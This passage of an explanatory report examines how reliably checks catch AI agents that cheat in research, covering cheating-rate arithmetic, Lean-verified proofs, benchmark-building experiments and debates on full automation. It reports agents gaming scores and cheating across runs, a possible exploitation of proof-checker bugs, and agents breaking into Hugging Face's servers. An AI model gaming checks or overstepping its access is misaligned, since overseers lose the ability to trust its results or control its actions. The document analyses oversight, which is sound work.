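
| Share of cases caught | p = 0.8% | p = 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 98% |
| 50% | 33% | 87% |
| 80% | 15% | 56% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 4% |

A check that catches 80% of cases makes the agent with the 4.1% rate about as safe as the agent with the 0.8% rate is without a check. But nobody knows what share of cases a check would catch in ordinary research. Laboratories can measure this for planted or previously discovered hacks, but not for kinds that nobody has thought of.

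The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and they often aren't. If 4.1% of tasks contain a flaw that leads the agent to cheat on every run, and the agent never cheats on the other tasks, the average rate is still 4.1%. But a laboratory that runs one task 100 times has only a 4.1% chance of seeing any cheating, and if it does see any, the agent will have cheated in all 100 runs.

This makes repetition much less useful. Suppose the laboratory runs a task five times and trusts the majority result. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least three of the five cheat is about one in 1,500. With the flawed task, it is one in 24, the same as for a single run. The chance can be higher still when agents share their work, because one accepted cheat makes others more likely, as in Vaid's experiments.

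An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Gray Swan averaged over 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one and never in the rest would have a cheating rate of 4%. That agent's safety for a particular laboratory depends almost entirely on whether the laboratory's work resembles the scenario where it cheats.

Checks vary between tasks as well. The two judges in BaitBench agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but on the coin-flip task one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Multiplying the average p by the average 1 − r can therefore be badly wrong. Take two equally common tasks:

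- On the first, the agent cheats in 0.2% of runs and the check catches 95% of cases.
- On the second, it cheats in 8% of runs and the check catches 5%.

The average cheating rate is 4.1% and the check's average detection rate is 50%, which suggests an undetected cheating rate of about 2%. The actual undetected rate is 3.8%, because most of the cheating happens where the check is weakest.

Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what an undetected case costs. Suppose p is 4.1% and an automatic check catches 80% of cases, which leaves 0.82% per run. If a false result would waste $50,000 of follow-up work, the expected loss is $410 per run, so paying someone about $200 to review each run is worthwhile if the review would catch most of the remaining cases. If a false result would waste only $500, the expected loss is about $4, and the review would cost more than it saves. This calculation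 is little help with an error that could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, because nobody can put a credible price on that.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, r can come very close to 1. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps to check practically by hand, so a computer generally does it.

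On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Nobody could have read it in a day, but a day was enough to certify it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met:

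- **The formal statement is correct.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined the wording.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

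Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reached the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which reports that all 175,187 files compile and that a second checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run these checks, but the scripts are public, and anyone can rerun them without Claude.

With a check like this, it hardly matters how often the agent goes wrong during the search. If 99 of 100 attempted proofs are nonsense or deliberate cheats, the checker rejects all 99 and the only loss is computing time. An agent can therefore search for days with nobody watching the mathematics. OpenAI's agents did so in September, when they proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, according to which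 the search took about 88 hours, and writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17.

The search for the Riemann proof was not wholly unsupervised, however. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the announcement in which Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine and guiding Claude to the right setting for them. Claude went far ahead only near the end. Without Alpöge, the check would have been just as reliable, but the search might not have succeeded.

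### What a proof checker leaves to people

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. This mistake is harmless because no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that n is less than 3, no n would satisfy both conditions, so the theorem would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

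Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom's recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the most complicated groups. For about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

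The checkers themselves can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs found in 2026, as AI models became very good at looking for them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner calls this concern theoretical and has not seen an agent try it without explicit instructions. The remedy was to write checkers that are formally proven never to accept a false proof. Two such checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

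A proof checker also examines only the result. A proof is valid even if the agent broke into someone's server while looking for it, and most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the right answers. Even a mathematical search therefore needs a secure sandbox and limits on what the agent may do. A checker cannot determine who deserves credit either. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with OpenAI's Codex, asked whether OpenAI's model had drawn on those sessions. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but the proof itself does not show whether the model drew on the sessions.

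Finally, people can know that a theorem is true long before they understand why. Rubinstein's explanation of the Riemann proof had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. A user who only needs the theorem can wait for the explanation, but it is much of what most mathematicians want from a proof.

### Research with no complete check

Empirical research has no equivalent of Lean. A program can confirm that a model scored 80% on a test of honesty, but not that the test measures honesty or that the result will hold for the next model. Research on making software faster is an exception, because a program can measure speed directly. According to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, this is why companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient.

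In AutoBenchmark, Li and colleagues had an agent build tests for other agents. This experiment falls between the two kinds of work because it has a score to optimise, that of the solvers, but the score doesn't measure most of what makes a benchmark good. In each of ten rounds, the agent wrote ten tasks with reference solutions and grading code. The system ran the reference solutions to confirm that the tasks were solvable, and then other agents attempted the tasks. An AI reviewer judged the benchmark on five criteria, and the next round started from the hardest version that had passed.

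The reviewer found faults that could not be seen from the scores. In one version, notes in the task files gave away the answers. In another, the agent cited a textbook chapter, but the file it had saved was a copy of a university's homepage. The main solver got a perfect score on each of the first three versions from the fully autonomous run, and only the review showed that the first failed all five criteria while the third failed only two. Low scores could also be misleading, as with one version of the rebuttal benchmark that was the hardest so far in its run but failed the review for feasibility.

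People could direct the agent before it started. Besides the benchmark on authors' rebuttals, it built one on dead ends, which asks whether an agent avoids proposing ideas that researchers have already tried and abandoned. Neither of the two models in the table took part in building the benchmarks, and lower scores again mean harder tasks:

| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
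|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttals | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttals | Detailed specification and sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Dead ends | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Dead ends | Detailed specification and sources | 52 | 84.4 |

The fall from 98.0 to 65.9 is the most striking comparison but one of the least controlled. There was only one autonomous run, the detailed specification came with extra sources, and the two benchmarks cover different subjects. Each benchmark has only ten tasks, so a single task can move the score by ten points, which is more than the difference between 90.7 and 84.4. One model, Muse Spark 1.1, built the tasks, graded the answers and reviewed the benchmarks, so any blind spot it has could affect all three.

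A second experiment better isolates the human contribution. The agent was building a benchmark of bugs that degrade training without raising an error. After five rounds it had stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies, one that continued alone and one that received three instructions from a person: give the solver a job lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade the solution by how the repaired program behaves.

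Muse Spark ended at 88.1 on the benchmark from the unaided copy and 64.2 on the benchmark from the other copy. Nemotron scored 83.8 and 48.8. Both copies had the same agent, subject and sources, so the instructions are the most likely cause of the gap. However, this was a single split, and another might have turned out differently.

### Joint work or full automation

Li and colleagues conclude that people and agents should do research together, an approach they call co-improvement. They argue that this still produces the best results, and that it is probably safer given how often agents game their scores. They also call choosing which problems are worth solving "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate". They expect the results to change as models improve, and suggest repeating AutoBenchmark to find out when.

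Li and colleagues see working with people as a skill that developers can train. Most training tasks are fully specified from the start, whereas real users leave things out and change their minds. They built simulated users from records of real coding sessions and trained models to work with them. On a hard programming benchmark where the requirements emerge over several turns, the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B rose from 37.2% to 50.6%. On a test of larger software projects, it rose only from 34.9% to 38.5%. These are programming tasks with automatic tests, so the gains don't show that a better-trained agent would help a person notice a false research result.

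Zhou and colleagues instead hope that Singularity-Bench will show when agents can move from assisting people to "taking end-to-end responsibility for building stronger successors". They object that many benchmarks confine the agent to a small part of the system, which can reduce AI development to tuning settings and hide larger improvements elsewhere. If an agent matches a mature human-built system, they count this as evidence that it could take over that part of the work. Opus 5.5 matched such systems on all six tasks, and they write that it "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", by which they mean the point where agents can fully take charge of AI development.

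Other results also favour automation. In TasteVal, the same model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. In Anthropic's August study, agents that started from an expert's proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

There is also an economic argument for leaving agents unsupervised. Kapoor and Narayanan question forecasts of explosive progress using Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If agents do 80% of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project becomes only 4.8 times faster. They mean this as a reason to expect slower progress, but a developer could equally treat it as a reason to remove the people.

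Much of this disagreement depends on how much of AI research can be turned into tasks with a reliable test. Every task in Singularity-Bench has a numerical target and a protected evaluation, so its results support leaving agents unsupervised on engineering tasks that have both. The results are much weaker evidence that an agent could decide what the next model should be like or whether it is safe. Those decisions are among the hardest tasks to supervise.

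Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He expects that to be enough for AI to improve itself. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree. They expect faster progress on narrow tasks such as efficiency, but not a broad, self-sustaining acceleration.

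Joint work may also take less time than the Amdahl's law example suggests. If people kept only 5% of the work, the project would be about 17 times faster instead of 4.8. In AutoBenchmark's split run, the only human input after the split was three instructions about how to build the tasks, none about what to measure.
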